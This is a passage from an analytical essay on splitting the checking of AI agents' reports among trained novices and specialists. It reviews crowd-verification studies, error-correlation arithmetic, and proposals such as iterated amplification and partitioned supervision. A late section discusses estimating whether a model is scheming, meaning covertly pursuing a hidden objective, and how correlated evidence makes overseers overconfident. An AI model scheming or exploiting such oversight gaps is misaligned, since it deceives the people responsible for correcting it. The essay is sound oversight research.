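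The experts' impressions also reflect almost none of the students' misses, because an expert reading the spreadsheet can spot a bad submission but can't see the posts that students looked at and wrongly passed over. Such misses do little harm to a police officer who wants extra leads, because he is no worse off than before. In the newspaper's case, a checker's miss means that a false claim goes into print. The study is decent evidence that professionals can turn real investigations into tasks for novices and get something they value. It provides very little evidence of how often the novices are right, which premise 1 depends on.

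### Weak submissions and missing context

Even the experts who were pleased said that only a fraction of the submissions were exactly what they wanted. The human rights investigator said that in the form's field for visual clues, some students usefully noted that a picture was taken in front of the Trump hotel, while others wrote "signs" or "a building". Some submissions were only loosely relevant, and others were news articles that students had pasted in without asking whether the source was reliable. Someone commented in one spreadsheet that footage posted in October dated from September, outside the period the expert had asked about.

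The human rights investigator blamed lack of time and a poor grasp of the background to the investigation. Students also complained about the lack of context. One worked out where a picture was taken, and enjoyed it, but never understood how this helped the expert. Another said it was hard to find what the expert wanted when the request was broad and he didn't explain what he was looking for. The experts accepted part of the blame. The law enforcement officer couldn't remember whether he had mentioned GoPro cameras and wished he had made sure to.

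These remarks support premise 2 only in part. Each team had a macrotask, an introduction from the expert and an hour to work. That is far more context than a Mechanical Turk worker gets, but it still wasn't always enough. More explanation would have helped, but in the homicide case it would also have revealed what the officer wanted to hide. A newspaper protecting its witnesses would face the same trade-off.

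Asking students to grade themselves didn't solve the quality problem. They scored each submission from 0 to 2 on how specific, relevant and verifiable it was. Averages ranged from 1.67 to 1.93, and 58% to 82% of the submissions in a session got full marks on all three. Two experts thought the scores were fairly accurate, but nobody used them during the sessions. If most submissions have perfect scores, a busy expert can't use the scores to decide which to read first. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest having software flag missing archive links and unverified sources, and having teams review one another's work.

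### Live feedback and the expert's workload

Experts steered the work through comments while it was under way. They sometimes asked for more evidence, such as quick confirmation that a protest was really in Brussels, and sometimes redirected the search. The local journalist, who wanted material on deer killed in and around a city, asked the students to avoid hunters' trophy pictures. They took a while to adjust, which he thought reasonable. In GroundTruth, an expert who noticed a flaw in the diagram halfway through could not correct the work this way.

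Students said quick comments showed them what the expert wanted and kept them motivated. When the comments came slowly, one student began to feel his submissions were less useful. Several thought they became faster and better over the semester, although another noticed no change. The students' ratings of themselves didn't rise.

All this feedback takes up the expert's attention. Four of the five experts said they kept up. The exception was the investigative journalist, who had asked for quantity because he preferred to decide later what was useful. He got 71 submissions in about an hour, or one every 51 seconds. He said that he works at his own speed when alone, but with several teams sending links he had to go faster and could no longer follow a single line of thought. He thought a session could last two hours without much harm, but that a full working day would be unsustainable.

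The journalist might have been even busier if the students had talked to him more. Several experts noticed that the teams rarely asked questions, and both sides wanted more conversation, but the journalist didn't see how he could find time for it. Thirty students is also a small crowd. Venkatagiri and colleagues mention in *CoSINT* that an event run by Trace Labs, a group whose volunteers look for missing people, drew almost 4,000 submissions from 250 teams in four hours. At the journalist's pace, one expert would need 56 hours to review them.

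This counts somewhat against premise 4, about the expert's time. An announcement to the whole class, such as the one about trophy pictures, takes the same time for 30 students as for 300, but commenting on individual spreadsheet rows takes more time as the number of students grows.

### CrowdSolve and its three tensions

Two years before the course, a much larger group of amateurs with far less training worked under experts. A company that runs true-crime conventions held the event, CrowdSolve, in Seattle in October 2019. More than 250 attendees paid between $329 and $799 each to spend three and a half days on two unsolved cases from Washington State. Nancy Moyer disappeared in 2009, and Karen Bodine was found dead in 2007. Venkatagiri and colleagues observed the event and interviewed 30 people, including organisers, experts, attendees and relatives of both women.

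Attendees first heard experts explain parts of a case, such as the autopsy report or suspects' statements, in 45-minute sessions. They then worked in teams of around ten on questions the experts had prepared. For one question, they searched a set of crime-scene photographs for clues to the victim's state of mind and her plans for the weekend. Venkatagiri and colleagues describe three tensions in this arrangement.

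**Experts and the crowd.** In the team sessions, about 75 people in ten teams competed for an expert's attention. Some teams kept an expert for a long time while others got none, and different teams asked the same questions. Venkatagiri and colleagues recommend that each team have a leader who agrees with the other leaders on what to ask. The students in OSINT Research Studios later found team leaders unnecessary, but their teams were less than half the size and rarely asked the expert anything.

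**Openness and security.** The police wanted new ideas, which required showing people the evidence, but a leak could have influenced a future jury. Everyone signed a confidentiality agreement, and the organisers handed out the files on paper and checked every evening that all of them had been returned. Beforehand, one organiser, a true-crime producer, had spent 350 to 400 hours, or roughly an hour and a half per attendee, putting the files in order and working out where the police needed help.

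Even so, people got both too much material and too little. Many felt overwhelmed by more than 100 pages of files, and one attendee had to write down names to keep track of people. But each group had received only a portion of the files, and another attendee said he could do nothing without "the whole puzzle". For future events that can't take place in one room, Venkatagiri and colleagues suggest dividing the files by period, person or place, with just enough of the overall picture to make each part usable. They don't say how to decide how much is enough, and the event didn't test this approach.

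**Entertainment and reality.** The attendees were true-crime fans, and their enthusiasm made them work hard. It also led some to visit the place where Bodine's body was found, although the organisers had warned people not to investigate on their own. One posted photographs of the place in the event's Facebook group. The families' presence reminded attendees that the cases were real, but it also made some too polite to ask about subjects such as a victim's drug use. Moyer's husband and daughter had to urge people to be direct.

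A tension similar to this third one arises in checking AI reports, where the work is duller. People will pay hundreds of dollars to work on a murder case, but few would pay to confirm the 140th flight record in a report. One student in OSINT Research Studios found even COVID vaccine misinformation boring because it was always in the news. A newspaper would have to pay its checkers or give them some other reason to stay careful.

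The event did produce leads. The detective in charge of both cases heard ideas he hadn't thought of, including a Canadian police database that might identify a car's make and model from a flake of paint. Suggestions like this are valuable even if only one person out of 250 makes them. But the organisers collected ideas systematically only on the last day, when some people had gone home, and their report to the police ranked ideas by how many attendees agreed with them, which could easily place the best idea near the bottom.

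Police had solved neither case when Venkatagiri and colleagues published their study in 2021. The researchers call the event a success by the participants' own definitions, which included supporting the families and having an unusual experience. As with the student course, nobody measured how many of the crowd's ideas were correct.

### What AI took over in the OSINT Clinic

Two of the course's designers, Mukhopadhyay and Luther (2024), then studied how novices work with AI help. For *OSINT Clinic*, they trained six undergraduates to find security weaknesses in small businesses using only public information. Over the academic year 2023–24, the students first listed what they found difficult, then tried ChatGPT on those difficulties in a series of workshops, and finally investigated three real businesses for about two and a half weeks each. The students' findings included outdated software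 on websites, staff email addresses in leaked data and an owner's home address in public records.

| Part of the work | What ChatGPT did | What the students still did |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Broke the job into subtasks and suggested who could do them | Made the final assignments |
| Collection | Suggested tools and wrote templates for recording findings | Searched websites, databases and social media |
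| Verification | Suggested further sources | Checked the sources, and ChatGPT's suggestions too |
| Analysis | Explained technical results and proposed remedies | Interpreted the results and chose the relevant remedies |
| Reporting | Organised notes and drafted text for clients | Edited the text and presented the findings |
| Supervision | Made tables for tracking tasks | Kept track of who was doing what |

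In OSINT Research Studios, the experts and researchers had done much of the work that ChatGPT took over. Before they had AI help, the clinic's students often duplicated one another's work and recorded findings in incompatible ways. One student asked ChatGPT for a list of subtasks, tools and techniques, and said "it worked perfectly". If a model can divide a job well, the supervising expert saves some preparation time. But students who asked for templates separately got different ones, so the team had to spend extra time making its documents match.

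It would also be unwise to let the model that wrote a report draw up the questions for checking it. A model that failed to notice that a remark was out of context, as in the Fauci clip, would be unlikely to suggest checking the context. A different model might, and the supervising expert could add questions that both models missed.

ChatGPT was least useful for investigating. Its answers were often too general to verify anything, and it had little information about small companies. Students had to research each tool it recommended because some were no longer available. They spent most of their time outside the chat window. When they rated how well AI supported a team leader's tasks, they gave monitoring progress the lowest rating.

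The students had promised the businesses confidentiality and didn't know what would happen to data they typed into ChatGPT, so they described situations in general terms. This probably made the answers even vaguer. The researchers supplied a program that removed personal details, but nobody used it because it took extra effort to set up.

All three businesses gave the assessments the highest possible ratings and wanted to take part again. But clients can't tell which weaknesses the students missed, and Mukhopadhyay and Luther did not compare the students' findings with a full professional assessment.

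The first workshops used ChatGPT 3.5 without web access, and the later ones used versions that are also long out of date. AI agents can now do much of the searching that the six students did by hand, as the newspaper's agent did when it collected videos and flight records. That leaves the newspaper's novices to do the verification, the part of the clinic's work where ChatGPT's help most needed checking.

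## Combining many small verdicts and counting the expert's time

After the novices judge their slices, the newspaper has to turn hundreds of verdicts into a decision about the report, and its specialists have to deal with everything the novices flagged. This works only if the verdicts combine reliably (premise 3) and the expert's time grows more slowly than the work (premise 4). Nobody has measured how often trained novices get such claims wrong, but we can still work out a good deal about both premises with simple arithmetic.

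### Three rules for one claim

Suppose three novices check each claim separately, and each misses 20% of faulty claims and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. These rates are invented. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one novice's mistake on a claim doesn't make another's more likely.

The newspaper could flag a claim if any of the three novices reports a problem, if at least two do, or only if all three do. If one report is enough, a faulty claim gets through only when all three novices miss it, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. But the probability that at least one novice raises a false alarm on a sound claim is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. If at least two reports are required, a faulty claim gets through when two or three novices miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%.

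| Rule for flagging a claim | Faulty claims missed | Sound claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 20% | 5% |
| Any of three | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.01% |

Majority rule is the only rule that improves on a single checker in both columns, but it still lets through one faulty claim in ten. In a report with 180 sound claims and 20 faulty ones, switching from majority to any-flag would catch about two more faults and add 24 false alarms. The extra false alarms are probably worth accepting for a claim about which army fired, but not for the spelling of a street name, so the newspaper could use different rules for different claims.

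### Shared blind spots

The idea of getting a reliable verdict by combining many less reliable ones goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. His jury theorem of 1785 states that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The newspaper's novices would not be fully independent, because they would have the same training, the same instructions and often the same search results. In GroundTruth's Honolulu session, the workers shared a misleading diagram, and none of them picked the right cell.

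Suppose each novice's miss rate stays at 20%, but half of those misses come from claims that fool all the novices, such as a caption in a dialect none of them reads well. The other half remain independent. This split is also invented.

| Checkers and rule | Faults missed if errors are independent | Faults missed with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 20% |
| Three, any flag | 0.8% | 10.1% |
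| Three, majority | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Nine, any flag | under 0.001% | 10.0% |
| Nine, majority | 2.0% | 10.1% |

Adding more novices cannot bring the miss rate below 10%, but it keeps increasing false alarms under the any-flag rule. If those false alarms stay independent, nine novices would together flag 37% of sound claims, so the newspaper would pay six more people and create more work for its specialists.

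A standard formula expresses this loss as an effective number of votes. If *k* checkers' errors have an average correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), their average verdict is only as steady as that of *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent checkers. This effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large *k* gets.

Researchers have measured ρ mostly for AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority verdict was right on 72% of the 1,000 items, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one would be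 expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges built from five small models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were much more accurate (91–93%), but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small models. This suggests that a supervising expert should choose checkers who are likely to fail in different ways. Theory also supports this. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Krishna Ladha with showing in 1992 that a majority can become more accurate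 when different groups of voters tend to err in opposite directions, even if some voters are poorly informed.

Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of votes does not measure accuracy. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. But *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product data, found that its panel beat every individual judge, even though the panel's effective number of votes was only about 2.6.

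People may err more independently than models do. Kohli gives effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators on three sets of such questions. That comparison favours people, though, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most of them shared would not count as an error.

### How well crowds judge the news

The best evidence on combining ordinary people's verdicts comes from experiments in which they rated news articles, and two of the main studies seem to contradict each other.

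For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for possible fact-checking. They recruited 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk, who each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from only the headline and opening sentence. Three professional fact-checkers each researched all 207 articles. The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, and all three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only 49% of the articles.

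The average rating of eight laypeople who also saw the publisher's name correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than the professionals' agreement with one another. Laypeople who didn't see the name needed a group of 12 to reach that level. The gains levelled off at about 26 people. Given one article that the fact-checkers mostly called true and one that they didn't, a crowd of that size rated the true one higher 86% of the time, though individual raters were often wrong. A rating took 36 seconds on average, and ten ratings cost about $0.90.

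*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reported less encouraging results. Professionals and laypeople each judged 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites within 72 hours of publication. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), a later piece by two of the researchers, adds that about 90 people rated each article and that simple rules, such as taking the most common answer, matched the professionals' verdict less than 63% of the time. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. By comparison, a single fact-checker matched the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. The best machine-learning methods for combining the ratings reached 68%, on a set of articles where the professional benchmark was 69.4%.

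Sanderson and Tucker point to three differences between the studies. Their articles all came from dubious sites, their raters saw the full text, and the stories were new. Many of the stories Allen and colleagues used were months or years old, so the truth about them was already well established.

A third experiment helps separate these explanations because it reused articles from both studies. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) collected 54 lay ratings for each of 368 articles, weeks or months after publication. They then compared how well panels of laypeople and panels of journalists predicted the rating of a journalist outside the panel. Laypeople did well on both sets of articles. Even on 98 of the articles from dubious sites, panels of 19 or more laypeople beat panels of three journalists. Dubious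 sources alone therefore don't explain the earlier poor result, and the freshness of the stories is a more likely cause.

Resnick and colleagues also found that the results of the two original studies differed less than they appeared to. Allen and colleagues had compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but each fact-checker with only one other, and an average is easier to match. Measured the same way, the crowd did slightly worse than one fact-checker. Godel and colleagues used only 135 articles, so chance could have moved their accuracy figures by about eight percentage points in either direction.

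The newspaper's biggest worry is how recent the claims are. Nobody has yet debunked the false claims in a report about last week's shelling, so the newspaper's novices would be in much the same position as the raters who did worse. The novices would have more training and time than those raters, but it is not clear how far that would make up for the lack of earlier debunking.

Resnick and colleagues also provide rare evidence on shared blind spots among people. Some of their raters searched for evidence themselves, while others reviewed links that earlier raters had found. A single rater usually did better with the ready-made links. But in groups of five, raters who had searched separately agreed better with the journalists in 98% of the resampled sets of articles. The researchers suggest that sharing links may have led raters to make the same errors. About 15 people who searched separately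 were equivalent to three journalists, but even 54 people with shared links were not. Giving every novice the same evidence may therefore make a newspaper's combined verdict worse, even if it improves the individual ones.

However, fewer people passed the entry test for the search task (28%, against 41% for raters who did no research), so those who remained may have been more careful to begin with. Checkers may also influence one another. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues noticed that second annotators whose expertise was slightly off the topic often deferred to the first annotator, which raised agreement without making the answers more accurate.

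All of these crowds rated each article as a whole, so the results are evidence about whether several people can judge one item, but not about whether verdicts on many parts can be combined into a sound verdict on the whole.

### From one claim to a whole report

Suppose checkers wrongly flag each sound slice with probability *a*, independently of the others. All *n* slices of a sound output then pass with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ, so at least one is flagged with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ. If *a* is 5%, the probability of at least one flag is 64% with 20 slices, and a flag is practically certain with 200. Majority voting among three of the illustrative novices reduces *a* to 0.7%, but a sound output of 200 slices would still get a flag 77% of the time. To bring that down to 5%, the checkers would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 3,900 sound slices.

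This is why a rule that works well for finding a location can fail for approving a report. A search succeeds if the crowd keeps the correct square, but a report is sound only if every claim in it is sound. If checkers wrongly flagged sound claims about half the time, as often as the crowds in Kohler and colleagues' experiments flagged wrong squares, more than 99% of sound reports with ten claims would get at least one flag.

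A flag should therefore be a reason to recheck the claim, not to reject the report. The number of flags can still be informative. If one illustrative novice checked each claim, a sound 200-claim report would collect about 10 flags and rarely more than 16, while a report with 20 faults would collect about 25. An editor could send the second report back to the AI agent without knowing which flags were right. The count would not reveal an error that was serious but isolated, because one extra flag would not stand out among about ten false ones.

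Noticing that a report has faults is also much easier than finding all of them. Under majority rule, the novices would almost certainly catch at least one of 20 faults, but would catch all 20 only 11% of the time. Under the any-flag rule, they would catch all of them 85% of the time if their errors were independent.

### The specialist's hours

A specialist who reviews everything spends the number of claims multiplied by the review time per claim. With a crowd, the specialist spends

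preparation time + (flagged claims × review time per claim).

The crowd saves the expert time only if preparation takes less time than reviewing the claims the crowd cleared would have. If the crowd clears half of the claims, it saves at most half of the review time, minus the time spent on preparation. Adding novices or paying them less wouldn't change this limit.

Suppose an AI report makes 200 claims, of which 20 are faulty. All the inputs in this example are illustrative. A specialist needs an hour to review each claim and always gets it right. Training the novices takes 20 hours of the specialist's time, and writing instructions and answering questions takes another six minutes per claim, so preparation takes 40 hours in total. Three novices check each claim, with the error rates used above.

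| Method | Claims flagged | Specialist's hours | Faults missed, independent errors | Faults missed, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist reviews everything | – | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Any of three | 46 | 86 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Majority of three | 19 | 59 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| All three | 10 | 50 | 9.8 | 7.4 |

The any-flag rule saves 57% of the specialist's time. Blind spots change the specialist's workload by less than three hours in every row, so an editor couldn't tell from the workload whether the report still contained two faults or none. The specialist would have to recheck some of the cleared claims to find out.

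The saving depends heavily on how many claims are unsupported and how long the specialist takes to review each one. Huang and colleagues found that 27% of the claims in their test set were unsupported, not counting the errors they had planted, although they had deliberately picked important and risky claims. At that rate, the any-flag rule would flag 74 claims, and the specialist's time would rise to 114 hours. Huang and colleagues also needed over 400 expert-hours to review 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim. If the newspaper's specialist took 25 minutes per claim instead of an hour, reviewing everything would take about 85 hours, and the crowd would save only 30% of that.

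On the other hand, the assumption that specialists are always right makes the first row look better than it should. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among those they gave to PhD-level experts. Working alone, the experts were right on only 60.8% of these hidden claims, even within their own specialities. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds, in which they judged disputes between their earlier verdicts and those of AI agents that gave reasons. Judging by the shares of expert time that Huang and colleagues report, a disputed claim took just over half as long in the first of these rounds as a claim had taken originally, and less than a third as long in the last two. Some of that gain came from the experts having seen the claims before. But the results suggest that a specialist could review a flag with evidence attached faster than a bare claim, and might judge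 it better. Vague flags would lose this advantage, and a specialist who has to read them as fast as they come in could end up as overloaded as the journalist in OSINT Research Studios.

The example also leaves out the novices' time. At half an hour per verdict, again an invented figure, 600 verdicts would take 300 hours, more than the specialist would have needed to review everything. The arrangement makes sense only if specialists are much scarcer or more expensive than novices. One clear benefit of dividing the work among 30 people is that each would judge only 20 claims. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues saw annotators start out focused and then get worse over long sessions.

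Under the any-flag rule, the specialist spends 20 hours on training plus about 20 minutes per claim. A report of 2,000 claims would take about 675 hours instead of 2,000, which is a large saving. But after the training, the hours still grow in proportion to the number of claims, at a third of the original rate, so strictly speaking premise 4 fails in this example. The crowd gives the newspaper a one-time gain, letting it check about three times as much with the same specialist hours. If the AI agent's output triples, the specialists will have about as much work as they did before the crowd helped. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect similar pressure across the economy, because computing power keeps making AI work cheaper while human time still limits verification.

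The 20 minutes consist of about six for preparation, six for reviewing real faults and eight for false alarms. Preparation time falls if many claims, like the forty flights, can share one set of instructions. Experienced novices could dismiss some false alarms before they reach the specialist, at the risk of dismissing real faults too. Better checkers can't reduce the time spent on real faults, because even perfect checkers would pass on all 20 real faults. Only a more accurate AI agent, or one that can correct its own errors once a novice points them out, would reduce that time.

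## Proposals for dividing the oversight of AI

The newspaper wants to check a report that an AI agent has already finished. The AI researchers who first proposed dividing up human judgement were mostly thinking of an earlier stage, when developers train a model by rewarding the answers people approve of. This training works only if people can judge the answers, so the researchers hoped to split a judgement that is too hard for anyone into many smaller ones that people can make.

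### Factored cognition

*Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit research group Ought, presents a thought experiment about a person who has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. They can look up facts and weigh a few considerations, but they can't learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. Suppose they can also hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who each have 15 minutes too but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Ought calls this a *one-step amplification*. If every copy can call on 100 more, the person has 10,100 helpers and about 2,500 hours of thought, with no one working for more than 15 minutes.

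The helpers don't know the overall task, so whoever writes a sub-question has to include all the necessary context in it. This is a much stronger version of premise 2 (context) than anything the open-source investigators tried. Even the students in OSINT Research Studios, who had an expert on a video call, complained that they didn't know what their work was for.

Researchers soon replaced the imaginary copies with real people. Ought (2018) reported about 100 participant-hours of early trials. In half of them, people answered questions by asking one another sub-questions, and in the other half they took turns on a single shared workspace. Ought later had people judge arguments about movie reviews one step at a time.

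### Iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned the idea into a way of training AI. Their method, *iterated amplification*, uses copies of the model being trained as the helpers.

1. A person gets a question that is too hard to answer directly and writes a sub-question that would help.
2. The current model answers it, and the person asks a few more.
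3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. A second model learns to imitate the person's sub-questions and combinations, so that the person doesn't have to repeat them millions of times.
5. The main model trains on the finished answers until it can give them directly.
6. The cycle starts again, with the improved model answering the sub-questions.

At first the model answers at random. The person can settle the easiest questions without it, and the model learns from those answers. It can then help with slightly harder questions. The model has something to learn from as long as a person with several copies of it does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that the division doesn't have to be efficient, since training would still work if ten copies together did only 10% better than one. Efficiency matters more to a newspaper that pays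 for every slice.

Their main example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system, where the outcome would take ten years to observe. The person could ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks, and then split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. Whoever combines the answers still has to decide how much extra money a shorter wait is worth, and the model is supposed to learn such values from how that person combines them.

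The experiments were much simpler and used five kinds of puzzle with exact answers, such as finding where an item ends up after someone shuffles 64 items the same way 32 times. This puzzle can be divided because 32 shuffles are 16 shuffles followed by another 16. The model learned all five kinds almost as quickly as one that trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved questions.

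A computer program divided every question in these experiments, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they did not test whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks. The most basic questions, such as where one shuffle moves an item, also always received correct answers, whereas at the newspaper novices supply those answers and may be wrong. The experiments are good evidence that a model can learn from its own earlier answers without going wrong, but they provide almost no evidence about premise 1 (slices that novices can judge).

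The finished model also answers in a single step and may use a different method from the one the person used to divide the questions. An editor who received such an answer would have no separate parts to check.

### Summarising whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) then tried dividing a task that people find slow to judge. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only a small part of a book at a time.

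A simple program cut each book into passages, and the model condensed each passage to between a fifth and a tenth of its length. The program then joined these summaries in groups, typically of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. They repeated this step until one summary covered the whole book. The program also showed the model its summaries of earlier parts for context. People trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had just been given, so they didn't have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that judgements from people who had read the whole book would each have cost over 50 times as much.

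For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, scores that some human summaries also got. On average, the model's summaries were still clearly worse than the human ones.

The whole-book summaries also scored much lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors at each level carried over into the next. This is direct evidence against the simplest version of premise 3 (combination), that a whole must be good if people approve of every part. Training on the higher levels didn't solve the problem, as a model trained only on the first section of each book did about as well as one trained on all the levels.

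Some errors could not be detected from the summarized passage alone. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the model summarized this as a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter shows that the request was for a dance. A checker who saw only the passage could easily have approved the summary. Wu and colleagues also mention mysteries, where an early detail matters only because of what comes later, and slowly growing love or resentment, where each sign is too small to include in a chapter summary. Showing the model earlier summaries can't help if they left out the detail.

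The same problem would affect a report on the shelled hospital. One delayed ambulance, one road closure and one deleted post might each look too minor to mention, but together they would suggest that somebody knew the attack was coming.

Dividing the books did make errors easier to trace. Anyone who doubted an individual fact in the final summary could trace it back through the levels of summaries to the original passage. A newspaper could similarly ask its AI agent to link each conclusion to its sources.

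Current models can read a whole novel at once, so there is less reason to divide one for them. Human judges are no faster than in 2021, and later work has concentrated on helping them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* cites a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people found more flaws in text summaries when an AI model assisted them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes selective division, in which the model handles the subtasks it is confident about and people handle the rest. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a related arrangement with human raters in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Selective division saves labour, but a mistake the model is confident about may never reach a person who would question it.

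### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Suppose the newspaper's agent says which of four weapons destroyed the hospital roof: an artillery shell, a rocket, an air-dropped bomb or a drone. The editor can reach one expert on each weapon but nobody who knows all four. The rocket expert may be able to rule out a rocket without knowing which other weapon it was. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from many such verdicts, even if nobody knows the right answers. Every expert sees the whole question, so the method avoids the loss of context that spoiled some of the book summaries.

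For each question with *K* options, the researchers pick one of the *K* specialists at random and ask whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. A yes identifies the correct answer, and a no rules out one option. They then calculate *q*, the share of questions with a ruled-out option on which the model chose that option. The model's accuracy is *A*.

- When the model is right, it can't have chosen the ruled-out option, because that option is wrong.
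- When the model is wrong, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options. The specialist has ruled out one of the same *K* − 1 at random, so the two match with probability 1 / (*K* − 1).

The model is wrong with probability 1 − *A*, which gives

*q* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1), and therefore *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*.

If each question has four options and the model picks the ruled-out one 10% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. Over 200 questions, the specialists would have caught 20 definite errors. The formula implies about 40 more but doesn't identify them. An editor could use the estimate to decide how far to trust the model on such questions in general, but not to approve a particular claim.

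The derivation assumes that each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out, whichever option the model chose. Picking the specialist at random ensures this if the specialists answer correctly. If specialists volunteered the options they could most easily exclude, the assumption would fail, because they would tend to exclude implausible options that the model also avoids. If the ruled-out option therefore matched the model's wrong choice one time in six rather than one in three, *q* would fall to 5%, and a model with 70% accuracy would appear to have 85%. Specialists' mistakes can instead make the estimate too low. If 5% of their "no" answers ruled out the correct answer, regardless of the model's choice, the same model would appear to have about 61%.

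The list of options also has to contain the right answer. If a gas explosion destroyed the roof, all four weapons experts would correctly say no. The model would always be wrong on questions like that, but the formula would put its accuracy at 25%.

A no carries less information than a full answer, so the method needs more verdicts. Matching the precision of *n* full answers takes *n* × (1 + (*K* − 2) / *A*) noes. That is just under four noes per full answer in the example above, but 71 if there are 16 options and the model is right 20% of the time. Yin and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On 496 reports, the noes gave an average accuracy estimate of 11%, compared with 19% from ordinary labels, and the estimates from noes varied widely between runs. On medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, the two estimates were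 69% and 70%.

Yin and colleagues also used scores from ruled-out options to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the results beat hand-designed arrangements on three benchmarks. But they generated all the verdicts from existing answer keys, not from doctors or financial analysts. The tests support the mathematics but do not show how often real specialists would be right. The method also needs specialists, and the newspaper is short of them, though each would have a narrower job than reviewing the whole report.

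### Slices on which experts disagree

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute raise a more general objection in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They consider a plan in which AI agents do the research on whether the next, more capable model is safe. Somebody then has to estimate the probability that this model is *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The researchers give two reasons why dividing up that judgement may not make it reliable.

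Some slices are still matters of judgement. A checker might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next model, and experts can disagree. Yet iterated amplification and *debate*, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, both assume that one person can judge each slice correctly. The newspaper has slices like this too, for instance whether the shape of a crater points to artillery. Taking the majority answer from three novices would hide the disagreement without settling it.

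The other reason is that doubts about different slices are often related. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the overseer starts with even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. Ten independent papers would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. If the shared theory makes the ten papers equivalent to one, they would reduce it only to 33%. An overseer who treated them as independent would be far too confident, even if every paper reported its own result accurately.

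Measuring the correlations may not be enough to prevent this. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, and an average correlation like the one Kohli calculated for AI judges would miss that. Having an AI agent pick out a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but the overseer would have to trust its selection. According to *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), safety engineers also still rely on expert judgement to assess the dependence between pieces of support in formal safety arguments.

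### Doing without independence

The best reply is that overseers don't have to assume independence, and an imperfect slice can still be useful. Bowkis and colleagues themselves accept that division helps as long as people can judge each slice correctly more easily than the whole, though they leave open how often this is true in alignment research.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building safety arguments, includes a cautious rule for combining related doubts. The doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims it rests on. If the conclusion follows from three claims with doubts of 1%, 2% and 2%, its own doubt is at most 5%. This is true even if all three claims come from the same source, because the probability that at least one of them is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong.

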